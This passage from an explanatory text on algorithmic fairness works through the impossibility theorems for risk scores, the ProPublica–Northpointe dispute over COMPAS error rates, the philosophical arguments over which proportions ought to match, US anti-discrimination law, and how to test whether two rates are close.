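### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about risk estimates, before anyone applies a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a score of v, a fraction v have the outcome.
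- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They showed that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly. The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores at each level add up to the number of people at that level who have the outcome, so the average score in the whole group equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

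(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

The average overestimate for people who are not re-arrested is x, and the average underestimate for people who are is 1 − y. The ratio of x to 1 − y must equal the base-rate odds. In a group with a base rate of .50, the two averages are equal, while in a group with a base rate of .30, the underestimate is more than twice the overestimate. Both x and y can be the same across the two groups only if the groups have the same base-rate odds or both averages are zero, which means perfect prediction.

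Chouldechova's result concerns predictive parity, which requires the high-risk label at one threshold to correspond to the same re-arrest rate in each group. The result of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns calibration, which has to hold at every score. Neither condition guarantees the other. Chouldechova notes that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the groups may have a different mix of scores above it. The two results also have different exceptions. A classifier that raises no false alarms and misses half of the re-arrests in each group satisfies Chouldechova's equalities at any base rates. If the base rates differ, it fails the conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, because its low-risk label corresponds to a higher risk in one group than in the other.

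COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so they cannot strictly be calibrated in this sense. The conflict between fairness criteria remains, however, because Matsui Smola and Smola prove a version of the result for any score whose values correspond to the same re-arrest rate in both groups and whose distribution within each outcome is also the same in both. They trace the conflict to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the limits apply equally to human decision-makers, since the proofs do not depend on where the forecasts come from.

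### Three classes

With three outcomes, the same reasoning applies to each pair. In the column "forecast: violent arrest", the ratio of people with a violent arrest to people with no arrest equals the ratio of the two outcomes' base rates times the ratio of the rates at which the classifier forecasts violence for people with each outcome. If every row divides among the columns in the same proportions for both groups but the base rates differ, the make-up of the columns must also differ, unless some cells are empty.

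The table below gives invented counts for two groups of 1,000 people each, with group 1 before the slash and group 2 after it. It uses counts because the usual summary, with one error rate per row and one per column, is too coarse to show how base rates link the proportions.

| Recorded outcome | Forecast: no arrest | Forecast: non-violent arrest | Forecast: violent arrest | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
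| No arrest | 270 / 210 | 100 / 60 | 80 / 80 | 450 / 350 |
| Non-violent arrest | 100 / 60 | 180 / 180 | 20 / 60 | 300 / 300 |
| Violent arrest | 80 / 80 | 20 / 60 | 150 / 210 | 250 / 350 |

All three classification errors and all three prediction errors are .40 in both groups, although 25 percent of group 1 and 35 percent of group 2 have a violent arrest. The groups differ in how the mistakes within each row are divided. Among people with no arrest, the classifier wrongly forecast violence for 18 percent in group 1 and 23 percent in group 2. In a two-by-two table each row contains only one kind of mistake, so equal classification errors would rule out a difference like this.

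### COMPAS in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods page behind *Machine Bias*, has the two tables that made this conflict famous. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and medium and high again count together as high risk. The counts are the original ones, before Barenstein's correction.

| | Black: high risk | Black: low risk | White: high risk | White: low risk |
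|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| Not re-arrested | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

These counts give false positive rates of 45 percent for Black defendants (805/1,795) and 23 percent for White defendants (349/1,488). The corresponding false negative rates are 28 and 48 percent. ProPublica concluded that the tool's errors overrated the risk of Black defendants and underrated that of White defendants. The result held when the reporters counted only high scores instead of both medium and high ones, with Black defendants three times as likely as White defendants to be falsely labeled high risk.

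Northpointe based its reply on the left-hand columns. A high-risk label was correct for 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63 percent) and 505 of 854 White defendants (59 percent), so it meant roughly the same thing for both groups. In a separate response, Chouldechova recounts, Anthony Flores and colleagues argued that calibration was the proper test and that COMPAS passed it. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, Northpointe's researchers also said that equal error rates are usually hard to achieve when base rates differ substantially.

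Both sides calculated correctly, and the first identity connects their results. The base-rate odds are 1,901/1,795 = 1.06 for Black defendants and 966/1,488 = 0.65 for White defendants. The likelihood ratios, which ProPublica printed under its tables, are 1.61 and 2.23, respectively. Multiplying each group's base-rate odds by its likelihood ratio gives odds of 1.70 and 1.45 that a high-risk label is right, or probabilities of 63 and 59 percent. The label was considerably weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a White one, but the higher base rate among Black defendants offset this.

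Chouldechova calls the gaps in the error rates a direct consequence of predictive parity and unequal base rates. That is true of the existence of a gap, but the size needs more explanation. The Black false positive rate is 1.91 times the White rate, and the formula splits this into three factors:

1.91 = 1.63 × 1.38 × 0.85.

The first factor is the ratio of the base-rate odds. If high-risk labels had been equally reliable for both groups and the false negative rates had been equal, the Black false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times the White one. The second factor reflects the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, .72 against .52, which predictive parity did not require. The third is below one because high-risk labels were somewhat more reliable for Black defendants. The distribution of scores in each group and the position of the threshold determined how the unavoidable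 imbalance was divided between the false positive and false negative rates.

If White defendants had the same error rates as Black defendants, 45 percent of the 1,488 with no re-arrest, or 667, would have a high-risk label. So would 72 percent of the 966 with a re-arrest, or 696. Northpointe's figure, the share of people labeled high-risk who were re-arrested, would then be 696 of 1,363, or 51 percent, for White defendants, compared with 63 percent for Black defendants. In total, 509 more White defendants would have a high-risk label than actually did, and 318 of them had no re-arrest.

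The opposite experiment equalises the prediction errors. Among all defendants together, 61 percent of high-risk labels and 69 percent of low-risk labels were right. Downey calculated the error rates a group would need at each base rate to match these figures. The last row of the following table applies his method to the two groups. Each cell gives the percentage for Black defendants first.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | High-risk labels wrong | Low-risk labels wrong | Labelled high risk |
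|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS as used | 45 / 23 | 28 / 48 | 37 / 41 | 35 / 29 | 59 / 35 |
| White defendants given the Black error rates | 45 / 45 | 28 / 28 | 37 / 49 | 35 / 25 | 59 / 56 |
| Both groups given the overall prediction errors | 53 / 17 | 20 / 58 | 39 / 39 | 31 / 31 | 67 / 27 |

If prediction errors had been fully equal, the false positive rate would have been three times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. COMPAS lies between the two extremes, which is why Downey calls it "tempered". The first row also shows that low-risk labels were wrong more often for Black defendants, a gap missing from the argument over high-risk labels.

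Barenstein's correction lowers both base rates but makes the conflict slightly worse, because it raises the ratio of the base-rate odds from 1.63 to 1.73. If White defendants had the same error rates as Black defendants in the corrected data, a high-risk label would be right about 41 percent of the time for a White defendant and 55 percent for a Black defendant.

All of this can happen even with a well-made score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* plots the proportions for a calibrated score in two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. The predictive values are nearly equal across the range of thresholds, but the error rates differ at every threshold.

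### How far apart base rates must be

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and no real pair of tables meets it. If the base rates differ by only a fraction of a point, the theorems still apply but nobody would notice the effect. The first identity gives a rule of thumb for when it becomes noticeable. Let q be the share of high-risk labels that are right. If two groups have equal error rates and slightly different base rates, each point of difference in the base rate changes q by about

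q(1 − q) / [p(1 − p)] points.

If error rates are equal across groups, each point of difference in the base rate p produces a difference of about one point in the reliability of the label, q, for COMPAS, where q is near .61 and p near .45. A 12-point gap in base rates therefore becomes a gap of about 12 points in reliability. For the merged forecasts of violence in Berk and Elzarka's tables, where q is near .22 and p near .09, each point of difference in the base rate produces about two points of difference in reliability. The ratio of the odds is almost the same for base rates of 7 and 11 percent (1.64) as for 39 and 51 percent (1.63), so comparing base rates by subtraction understates the conflict between equal error rates and equal reliability for rare outcomes such as violent crime.

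Predicted shares are much less sensitive when the classifier is weak. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, for any yes-or-no forecast,

(gap in base rates) × (TPR − FPR) ≤ (gap in predicted shares) + (larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR).

COMPAS has a TPR − FPR of at most .29 in either group, and multiplying that by the .12 difference in base rates gives about .035. So the gaps on the right only have to add up to about 3.5 points. In the second row of the COMPAS table, where the error rates are equal, the predicted shares differ by three points, while the reliability of high-risk labels differs by twelve. A more accurate classifier would widen the gap in predicted shares.

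For risk scores, Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that meeting their three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but their bound is loose. If each condition holds to within 5 percent, the formula in their proof implies only that the base rates are within about 32 points of each other or that prediction is fairly good. Matsui Smola and Smola give a tighter bound that grows in proportion to the tolerances. For a perfectly calibrated score, the gap in base rates times the score's average distance from the outcome (counted as 0 or 1) cannot exceed a weighted average of the two balance gaps. With an average distance of .40 and base rates 12 points apart, the product is .048, so the groups' average scores must differ by at least 4.8 points among people who were re-arrested, among those who were not, or both. If the base rates were four points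 apart, the minimum would be 1.6 points.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a way to turn group-calibrated scores into decisions with equal prediction errors across groups. It also shows that small calibration errors can make those prediction errors only slightly unequal. For example, if the scores are off by at most three points, the groups' prediction errors can differ by at most six points.

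An earlier paper, *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023), gives the most optimistic reading of these tolerances. It counts the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that two groups could have if each proportion had to match only within a margin. On a grid of whole percentages, there are 3,640 possible combinations with no margin and 199,314 with a ten-point margin. With a five-point margin, many combinations remain as long as the base rates are less than 20 points apart, and there are most when both base rates are near 50 percent, as one would expect from the odds.

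Bell and colleagues derived an exact formula for the case where overall accuracy replaces predictive value as one of the three conditions. If the margin is γ and the base rates differ by ε, the share of all pairs of error rates that can satisfy the three conditions is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε². With a five-point margin, the share is 100 percent when the base rates are 10 points apart, 75 percent at 20 points and 44 percent at 40 points.

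A combination of rates can be possible but still undesirable. To offset a higher base rate in one group, the classifier's likelihood ratio has to be lower in that group, so the allowed differences always have to run in the same direction. For the COMPAS base rates, one combination that keeps every gap within five points has a false positive rate of 20 percent for White defendants and 25 percent for Black defendants, and false negative rates of 52 and 57 percent. High-risk labels would then be right 61 percent of the time for White defendants and 65 percent for Black defendants, but the classifier would make both kinds of error more often for Black defendants.

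Even if a combination is possible, people may be unable to train a classifier that produces it. Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for sets of people whose selection would meet all three conditions. The search sometimes failed even though it used the recorded outcomes, which a forecaster does not have. They found no suitable set of any size they tried in results from a Ukrainian language exam, where the base rates were 4 percent for women and 11 percent for men. They found suitable sets containing from 5 to 55 percent of the people in New York data on travel times, where base rates ranged from 49 to 69 percent across racial groups.

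All of these results assume that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead models people who decide whether to comply with a rule by weighing the burden of complying against what they gain from the classifier's decision. Base rates then depend on incentives, so an authority could in principle make every proportion match by inducing both groups to comply at the same rate. But if complying is systematically more burdensome for one group, this works only when the authority gives the same forecast different consequences for each group.

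## Which proportions ought to match

When base rates differ, some gaps between the two tables will remain whatever the developer does, so anyone comparing them has to decide which gaps are unfair. Philosophers and lawyers have defended nearly every proportion in the table as one that should match, and some think that no proportion can settle the question.

### The case for equal classification errors

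Suppose Broward County releases two defendants on the same day, one Black and one White, and police never arrest either of them again. The Black defendant was still about twice as likely to have had a COMPAS score that can lead to jail. ProPublica's complaint is based on the idea that people who would not reoffend should be equally likely to be labelled dangerous, whatever their race.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends a more cautious version. Hellman notes that any decision rule involves a trade-off between two kinds of error. Airport screeners search many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts follow Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a court required proof beyond reasonable doubt for White defendants but only a balance of probabilities for Black defendants,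 everyone would call it discrimination. Hellman argues that applying Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio only to White defendants would be the same wrong, expressed as a ratio of errors instead of a standard of proof.

She therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, and calls a match between groups "error ratio parity". In ProPublica's tables the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants. Berk and colleagues' similar criterion, treatment equality, uses the numbers of errors instead of the rates, which gives 1.5 and 0.8. By either measure, false positives were more common than false negatives for Black defendants, and the reverse was true for White defendants.

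Hellman treats such a gap as a warning rather than proof of unfairness. If police arrested the first hundred people they met on the street, a court's ratio of errors would change greatly even if its standard of proof stayed the same, because it would be trying different people. She thinks an agency that finds a gap should spend more on checking its data, since arrests may reflect policing as well as crime. It should also hesitate to use accurate data when the difference between the groups results from past mistreatment. Her example is a parole board that learns that prisoners who were abused as children reoffend more often. If the board counts the abuse against them, it adds to the harm from an injustice they have already suffered, which she calls "compounding injustice".

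### Long's reply: would anyone prefer the other group?

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He asks the reader to imagine a teacher who marks papers from two discussion sections. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and the teacher sometimes gives the wrong grade.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers deserving an A | 20 | 10 |
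| Papers deserving a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers deserving an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in Section 2, whom Long calls Filbert, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as their counterparts in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the same teacher would have marked his paper the same way. Filbert can complain that his grade was wrong, but not that the teacher was unfair to Section 2.

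Long turns this into a general argument. A higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to prefer being in the other group. If nobody has such a reason, nobody has grounds to complain that the procedure is unfair, so the gap in false positive rates is not enough to make it unfair.

Long's example is flawed because it equalises the reliability of Bs only. His numbers imply that an A is wrong 10 percent of the time in Section 1 and 40 percent in Section 2. Correcting this flaw widens the gap that Long has to explain. If both grades were wrong 20 percent of the time in both sections, about 7 percent of A papers would get a B in Section 1 and about 47 percent in Section 2.

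A more serious difficulty is that Long assumes Filbert keeps the same paper, and therefore the same grade, when he changes sections. A defendant's "paper" is largely a record of past arrests, and a Black defendant might have had a shorter record if he had been White and behaved the same way. He would then have a reason to prefer the other group. Long accepts that arrest data can be biased but treats this as a separate problem. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, identify conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to "envy freeness", economists' term for when nobody would rather have someone else's treatment. Long's first premise therefore cannot hold in every setting.

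In his second argument, Long supposes that a county uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of re-arrest. Among people with no re-arrest, Black defendants would receive the money about twice as often as White defendants. To equalise the false positive rates, the county would have to make it harder for Black defendants to qualify or easier for White defendants. Long thinks fairness gives the county no reason to do either. The case shows that the moral significance of a gap in false positive rates can vary, but it does not settle whether the gap matters when a high score leads to jail. Hellman agrees that a higher false positive rate would matter less if a high score brought services instead of detention.

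Long also tries to explain why equal error rates seem fair. If an organiser knew that 150 people were all eligible for a trip and had to exclude 30, a fair lottery would give each man and woman the same chance of exclusion. A court cannot hold that lottery because it doesn't know which defendants would not reoffend. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. How this principle bears on the disagreement depends on what justifies detention. If the justification is that a person would in fact reoffend, the principle supports equal error rates. If it is the risk indicated by the available evidence, the principle supports treating people with equal estimated risk alike.

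Long still finds some uses for the false positive rate. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further mistaken detention may do more damage than the last. A gap in false positive rates between groups can also be a sign of miscalibration or of an underlying inequality, and outsiders may draw harmful generalisations from it.

### The case for equal prediction errors

The main argument for equal prediction errors is Berk and colleagues' point that an official has only the forecast to go on. A judge at a bail hearing does not yet know which defendants will not be re-arrested, so an error rate among them is of little direct help.

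A forecast does harm if its reliability depends on race. Long imagines that a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of re-arrest for a White defendant but only 60 percent for a Black defendant. If a judge does not know this and detains everyone with a score of 8, White defendants face a 20 percent risk of needless detention and Black defendants face a 40 percent risk. A judge who knows about the difference has a reason to consider race when reading the score, which most people who want a neutral tool hope to avoid.

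Equal reliability can coexist with very unequal burdens, however. Hellman illustrates this with an exam on which students receive an A or a C:

| | Women, prepared | Women, unprepared | Men, prepared | Men, unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 60 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Grade C | 6 | 14 | 22 | 57 |

Among those who got an A, 75 percent of the women and 76 percent of the men were prepared. Among those who got a C, 70 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men were unprepared. An employer could therefore trust the grades about equally for women and men. Yet 58 percent of the prepared men got a C, compared with 9 percent of the prepared women, and 59 percent of the unprepared women got an A, compared with 8 percent of the unprepared men.

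Hellman concludes that prediction error measures what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness mainly concerns what the official does. Belief and action are harder to separate than she suggests, because an official who detains people based on a belief wrongs them if the belief is less reliable for their group. She accepts that unequal reliability can be unfair, but says it depends on the direction of the errors, since giving a group scores that are too favorable may be less troubling than giving it scores that are too harsh. Equal prediction errors also do not guarantee good intentions because, as Long notes, someone could choose a calibrated tool precisely because it leaves one group worse off.

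### Calibration alone: people, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness requires none of the usual statistical criteria except perhaps calibration within groups. His method is to describe a predictor that is plainly fair and see which criteria it fails. Fairness cannot require anything that a fair predictor lacks. The case runs as follows:

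1. Each person receives a coin at random. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its chance of landing heads.
2. Each person goes at random to room A or room B.
3. The predictor reads the label and uses that number as the person's risk score.
4. It forecasts heads if the number is above .5 and tails if it is below.
5. Everyone flips their coin, and an analyst makes a confusion table for each room.

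Suppose room A has 12 people whose coins are labeled .75 and 8 whose coins are labeled .125, while room B has 10 people with coins labeled .6 and 10 with coins labeled .4. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. Room A therefore has 9 heads from the .75 coins and 1 from the .125 coins, and room B has 6 from the .6 coins and 4 from the .4 coins. Both rooms have a base rate of 10 in 20.

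| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | .69 | .52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | .31 | .48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Forecasts of heads that are wrong | 3/12 | 4/10 |
| Forecasts of tails that are wrong | 1/8 | 4/10 |
| Ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
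| Overall error | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Predicted share for heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Forecasts of heads for each actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Every row differs between the rooms, although the predictor ignores which room a coin is in and nobody could forecast the coins better. Only calibration holds in both rooms, because coins with a score of x land heads a fraction x of the time in each. The impossibility results cannot explain the gaps, since the base rates are equal. The rooms differ in how predictable their coins are, because most coins in room A have a chance of heads far from .5, while those in room B have a chance close to it.

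A calibrated predictor can produce a lower false positive rate for the group with the higher base rate if that group's cases are clearer. Long describes the opposite result as unavoidable. If four people with .75 coins join room A and three of their coins land heads, the room's base rate rises to 54 percent, but its false positive rate is 4/11, or 36 percent, still below room B's 40 percent.

### Objections to the coins

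The most obvious objection is that race is nothing like a room. Hedden agrees that rooms are not socially constructed, that nobody was oppressed for being in one, and that a room does not affect how a coin lands. He replies that one possible case is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. He also offers a second version, in which an analyst scores real people for something like recidivism with a perfectly calibrated tool and assigns them to rooms at random. Injustice may have shaped these people's features, but the tool does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

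Hedden gives too little attention to the random assignment. Dividing these 40 people at random into two rooms of 20 would produce this exact arrangement about once in 138 billion tries. That does not refute him, since he needs only a possible case. But random assignment of thousands of defendants would almost always produce nearly matching tables, so a large gap between real groups means that they differ in something connected with the forecasts or outcomes. Hedden accepts that a gap can be some evidence of unfairness, and that how strong it is depends on the two populations.

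Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises an objection that she developed with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. A coin's label describes that one coin, whereas most machine learning forecasts a person's behaviour from data about other people. They argue that these two kinds of prediction are morally different and call for different fairness constraints. Hedden's second version uses people instead of coins, but it does not fully answer the objection because it still stipulates that each person's score equals that person's own probability, which no real risk tool can guarantee.

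Other critics dispute that fairness always requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that people do not regard every lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and argues that algorithms should not face a stricter test. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe one case where violating calibration is unfair and another where it is not. The philosopher Benjamin Eva gives an example in which a score of 5 percent corresponds to an actual risk of 3.75 percent for young drivers but 2.5 percent for old ones, which disadvantages the old. At a score of 10 percent, the miscalibration favours the old, and the two discrepancies offset each other. Eva concludes that the tool is fair to both groups.

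He proposes "base rate tracking", which requires a difference between two groups' average scores to correspond to a difference in their base rates. Hedden's coins are not a counterexample, because the average score in both rooms is .50, which equals the base rate, as it must for any calibrated score.

The most detailed objection comes from Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Defenders of calibration usually say that it makes a score mean the same thing for members of different groups. Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups at once. She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of eight kinds of people. The table shows the percentage of each kind who have the predicted outcome.

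| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80 | 80 |
| Black, aged 20 | 100 | 60 |
| White, aged 35 | 100 | 60 |
| White, aged 20 | 90 | 70 |

This tool is calibrated by race, since the figure averages 80 percent for both Black and White people. It is also calibrated by age, and by race and age together. It is badly miscalibrated by sex, with 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily is a White woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80 percent if the judge thinks of her as White, 67.5 percent as a woman, and 70 percent as a White woman of 20. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these groups the reference class problem. The judge cannot use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score unless race is the right way to group her.

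Checking calibration for more groups helps, but Hu shows that no imperfect tool can be calibrated for every possible group, because somebody could define a group consisting only of the people it gets wrong. She also considers the weaker claim that calibration by race guarantees only that a score means the same for the two racial groups on average, but finds this "cold comfort" to an individual whose own score may be misleading.

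Hu's objection about reference classes doesn't change the main result of Hedden's coin example, that fair predictors can fail the other criteria. It does weaken his brief positive argument for calibration, which is that miscalibration by group "seems to amount to" treating people differently because of their group. Hu allows that calibration may have some other justification, and that people can keep using it to look for problems. In practice, someone who compares tables by race and finds matching reliability for Black and White defendants should then make the same check for men and women, and for older and younger defendants, within each race.

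### The case for equal predicted shares

Detention does harm even when the forecast that led to it is right. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, cites research showing that people in pretrial detention are more likely to plead guilty and receive long sentences, and that imprisonment harms prisoners' health, job prospects and families. Someone worried about mass incarceration therefore has a reason to look at how many people a tool labels high risk, not only at how many of those labels are wrong. In Broward County, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of White defendants. At the White rate, about 890 fewer Black defendants would have had such a score.

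The effect of the predicted share on who is jailed depends on how officials use the labels. Green reports that after Kentucky made a pretrial tool mandatory, release became more common for low- and medium-risk defendants and less common for high-risk ones. Two jurisdictions with the same predicted shares could therefore have very different jail populations.

The standard objection is that the predicted share is calculated without using outcomes. Hedden points out that a tool that made perfect forecasts would fail this criterion whenever base rates differed. In ProPublica's data, such a tool would label 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants high risk. Mayson (2019) adds in *Bias In, Bias Out* that a tool designed to equalise these shares would have to rank people within each race instead of assessing each person's risk.

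This objection accounts for only part of the gap, because a perfect forecaster would produce a gap of 12 percentage points and COMPAS produced one of 24. Hedden mentions a variant that takes base rates into account by dividing the number of people forecast to have the outcome by the number who have it. For COMPAS the result is 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for White defendants, so the tool forecast more re-arrests than occurred among Black defendants and fewer among White defendants. A fair predictor can fail this variant too, as the coin example shows, but readers who think outcomes should count will find it more useful than the raw share.

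### Critics who reject every proportion

Mayson, a law professor, thinks the search for the right proportion misses the source of the problem. In her view, all prediction projects the past into the future. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast will predict that they will be arrested more often in the future, whether it comes from a program or a judge's intuition. She thinks that removing inputs that correlate with race, or adjusting the outputs until they match, distorts the picture of the past that the forecast relies on. Going back to human judgement makes that picture less clear and leaves the inequality in place.

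She would change what officials predict and how they respond. If the only available data are a poor guide to serious crime, she thinks courts should not use them to justify locking people up, and should not predict "any arrest" instead just because it is easier to measure. Where the data are good enough, she wants the usual response to high risk to be support, such as services, where possible.

Green is less willing to keep the tools. He judges reforms by whether they reduce reliance on prisons, and argues that risk assessments may make imprisonment look scientific and therefore more legitimate. The tools appear objective, but he finds that they depend on many choices made by officials. For example, the highest risk category in some tools corresponds to a re-arrest rate as low as 3.8 percent. In New Jersey, police re-arrested several defendants whom courts had released while they faced gun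 charges. The Attorney General's office then pressed the courts to change the tool so that it would recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk.

Green reads the impossibility results as proof that equal rules cannot produce substantive equality, which takes account of people's unequal circumstances. The theorems prove less than that, because they concern proportions in a table, not social conditions. His examples support his view better, since they show that a change of policy can alter who goes to jail while the tool's estimates, and so any comparison of their accuracy, stay the same.

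Two more recent critics also focus on consequences. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only vaguely related to what happens to people. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, says that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, and proposes that researchers measure how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare.

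When measuring a tool's consequences, the law professor Aziz Huq would include people who never receive a score. Much violent crime takes place between people of the same race, so a tool that wrongly detains some Black defendants might also protect Black victims. Hellman rejects this way of offsetting harm. In her exam example, prepared men who wrongly get a C become weaker competitors for jobs, which helps unprepared men who never took the exam. She thinks nobody would tell the prepared men that this made their grades fair. Her reply is a good argument against the claim that the benefit cancels out the harm, but a legislature deciding whether to adopt a tool would still need to know about both.

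### What American law asks

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, from disparate impact, in which a practice that is neutral on its face burdens one group more heavily and lacks an adequate justification. Comparing two confusion tables produces evidence of unequal effects, so it fits most naturally into a disparate-impact claim.

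Trying to remove those effects can lead to a claim of disparate treatment. Hellman concludes that the law forbids a tool from using different high-risk cutoffs for Black and White defendants. She thinks the law sometimes allows a tool to use race to decide which other facts are informative, for instance if unstable housing predicts re-arrest for White defendants but not for Black defendants. Many developers assume the law forbids this too.

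The US Constitution offers little help to a defendant who can show only unequal effects. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate impact does not by itself violate equal protection. It applied a similar rule to criminal punishment in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a White police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjusting for dozens of other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was White as when the victim was Black. The Court assumed the study was sound but ruled against him by five votes to four, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. A defendant who presented only a gap in false positive rates would still have to prove such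 a purpose.

Some civil rights statutes allow claims based on impact, but the best-known numerical test compares predicted or actual selection rates, not errors. Under federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of another's is a warning sign. If a low COMPAS score counted as selection, the rates would be 41 percent for Black defendants and 65 percent for White defendants, a ratio of .63. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, warn that the four-fifths test is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, even in employment, and that it can flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones.

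Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers bodies that receive federal money, is the more relevant statute for courts and police departments. Private individuals have been unable to sue under its disparate-impact regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations.

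No leading American decision has treated a gap in error rates as proof that a risk tool discriminates. The closest is *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about due process, not racial discrimination. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing but required a written warning that some studies had questioned whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk. In 2019, Mayson found no useful guidance in the law on which measure of equality to prefer. Bambauer and Zarsky say in *Fair-Enough AI* that AI policy documents also offer little help in choosing between competing kinds of unfairness.

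California has gone further than most states. A 2019 law requires its pretrial agencies to test their risk tools for any disparate effect or bias by race, ethnicity or gender, but it doesn't specify which proportion has to match. The state's Racial Justice Act of 2020, which legislators passed partly in response to *McCleskey*, lets defendants use statistics to challenge racial disparities without proving that anyone intended them. The act describes statistical comparisons of charges, convictions and sentences, so a defendant would still have to connect a gap in a tool's error rates to one of those.

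## How close is close enough

Whichever proportion an analyst thinks should match, it will almost never be identical for Black and White defendants. Chance can produce a small gap even when the classifier treats the groups alike, or mask a real difference. The analyst therefore needs to know how large the real gap could be, given the data, and how large a gap would matter.

### Sampling error

Suppose the test data contain 300 Black and 300 White defendants with no recorded re-arrest, and the classifier flagged 90 in each group. Both false positive rates are 30 percent. The standard error of the difference between two such rates, r₁ and r₂, is

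√[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂] = √(.21/300 + .21/300) = .037.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 7 points. The true rate for Black defendants could easily be 7 points higher or lower than the rate for White defendants, even though the two rates match exactly in the sample.

The n in this formula is the total number of people in the row or column used to calculate the proportion, not the size of the whole group. The formula assumes that each person appears once. If the file lists cases instead of people, someone arrested five times appears five times, and the interval will be too narrow.

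In ProPublica's counts, the COMPAS false positive rates for Black and White defendants differ by 21 points. The 95 percent interval for that gap runs from 18 to 25 points, so sampling error cannot explain it. High-risk labels were wrong 41 percent of the time for White defendants and 37 percent for Black defendants, and the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from just below zero to 7.7 points.

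### Showing that two rates are close

A test that finds no statistically significant difference between two rates does not show that the rates are the same, though analysts often report it that way. If the true false positive rates were 30 and 35 percent, a conventional test with 300 people in each group would miss the difference about three times in four. With fewer people the test would miss it more often, so a classifier is more likely to pass when the agency collects less data.

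An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as some stated margin, and the data have to rule this out. The steps are:

1. Choose the proportion to compare and the largest tolerable gap, before looking at the results.
2. Calculate the difference between the groups and its standard error.
3. Calculate a 90 percent interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction.
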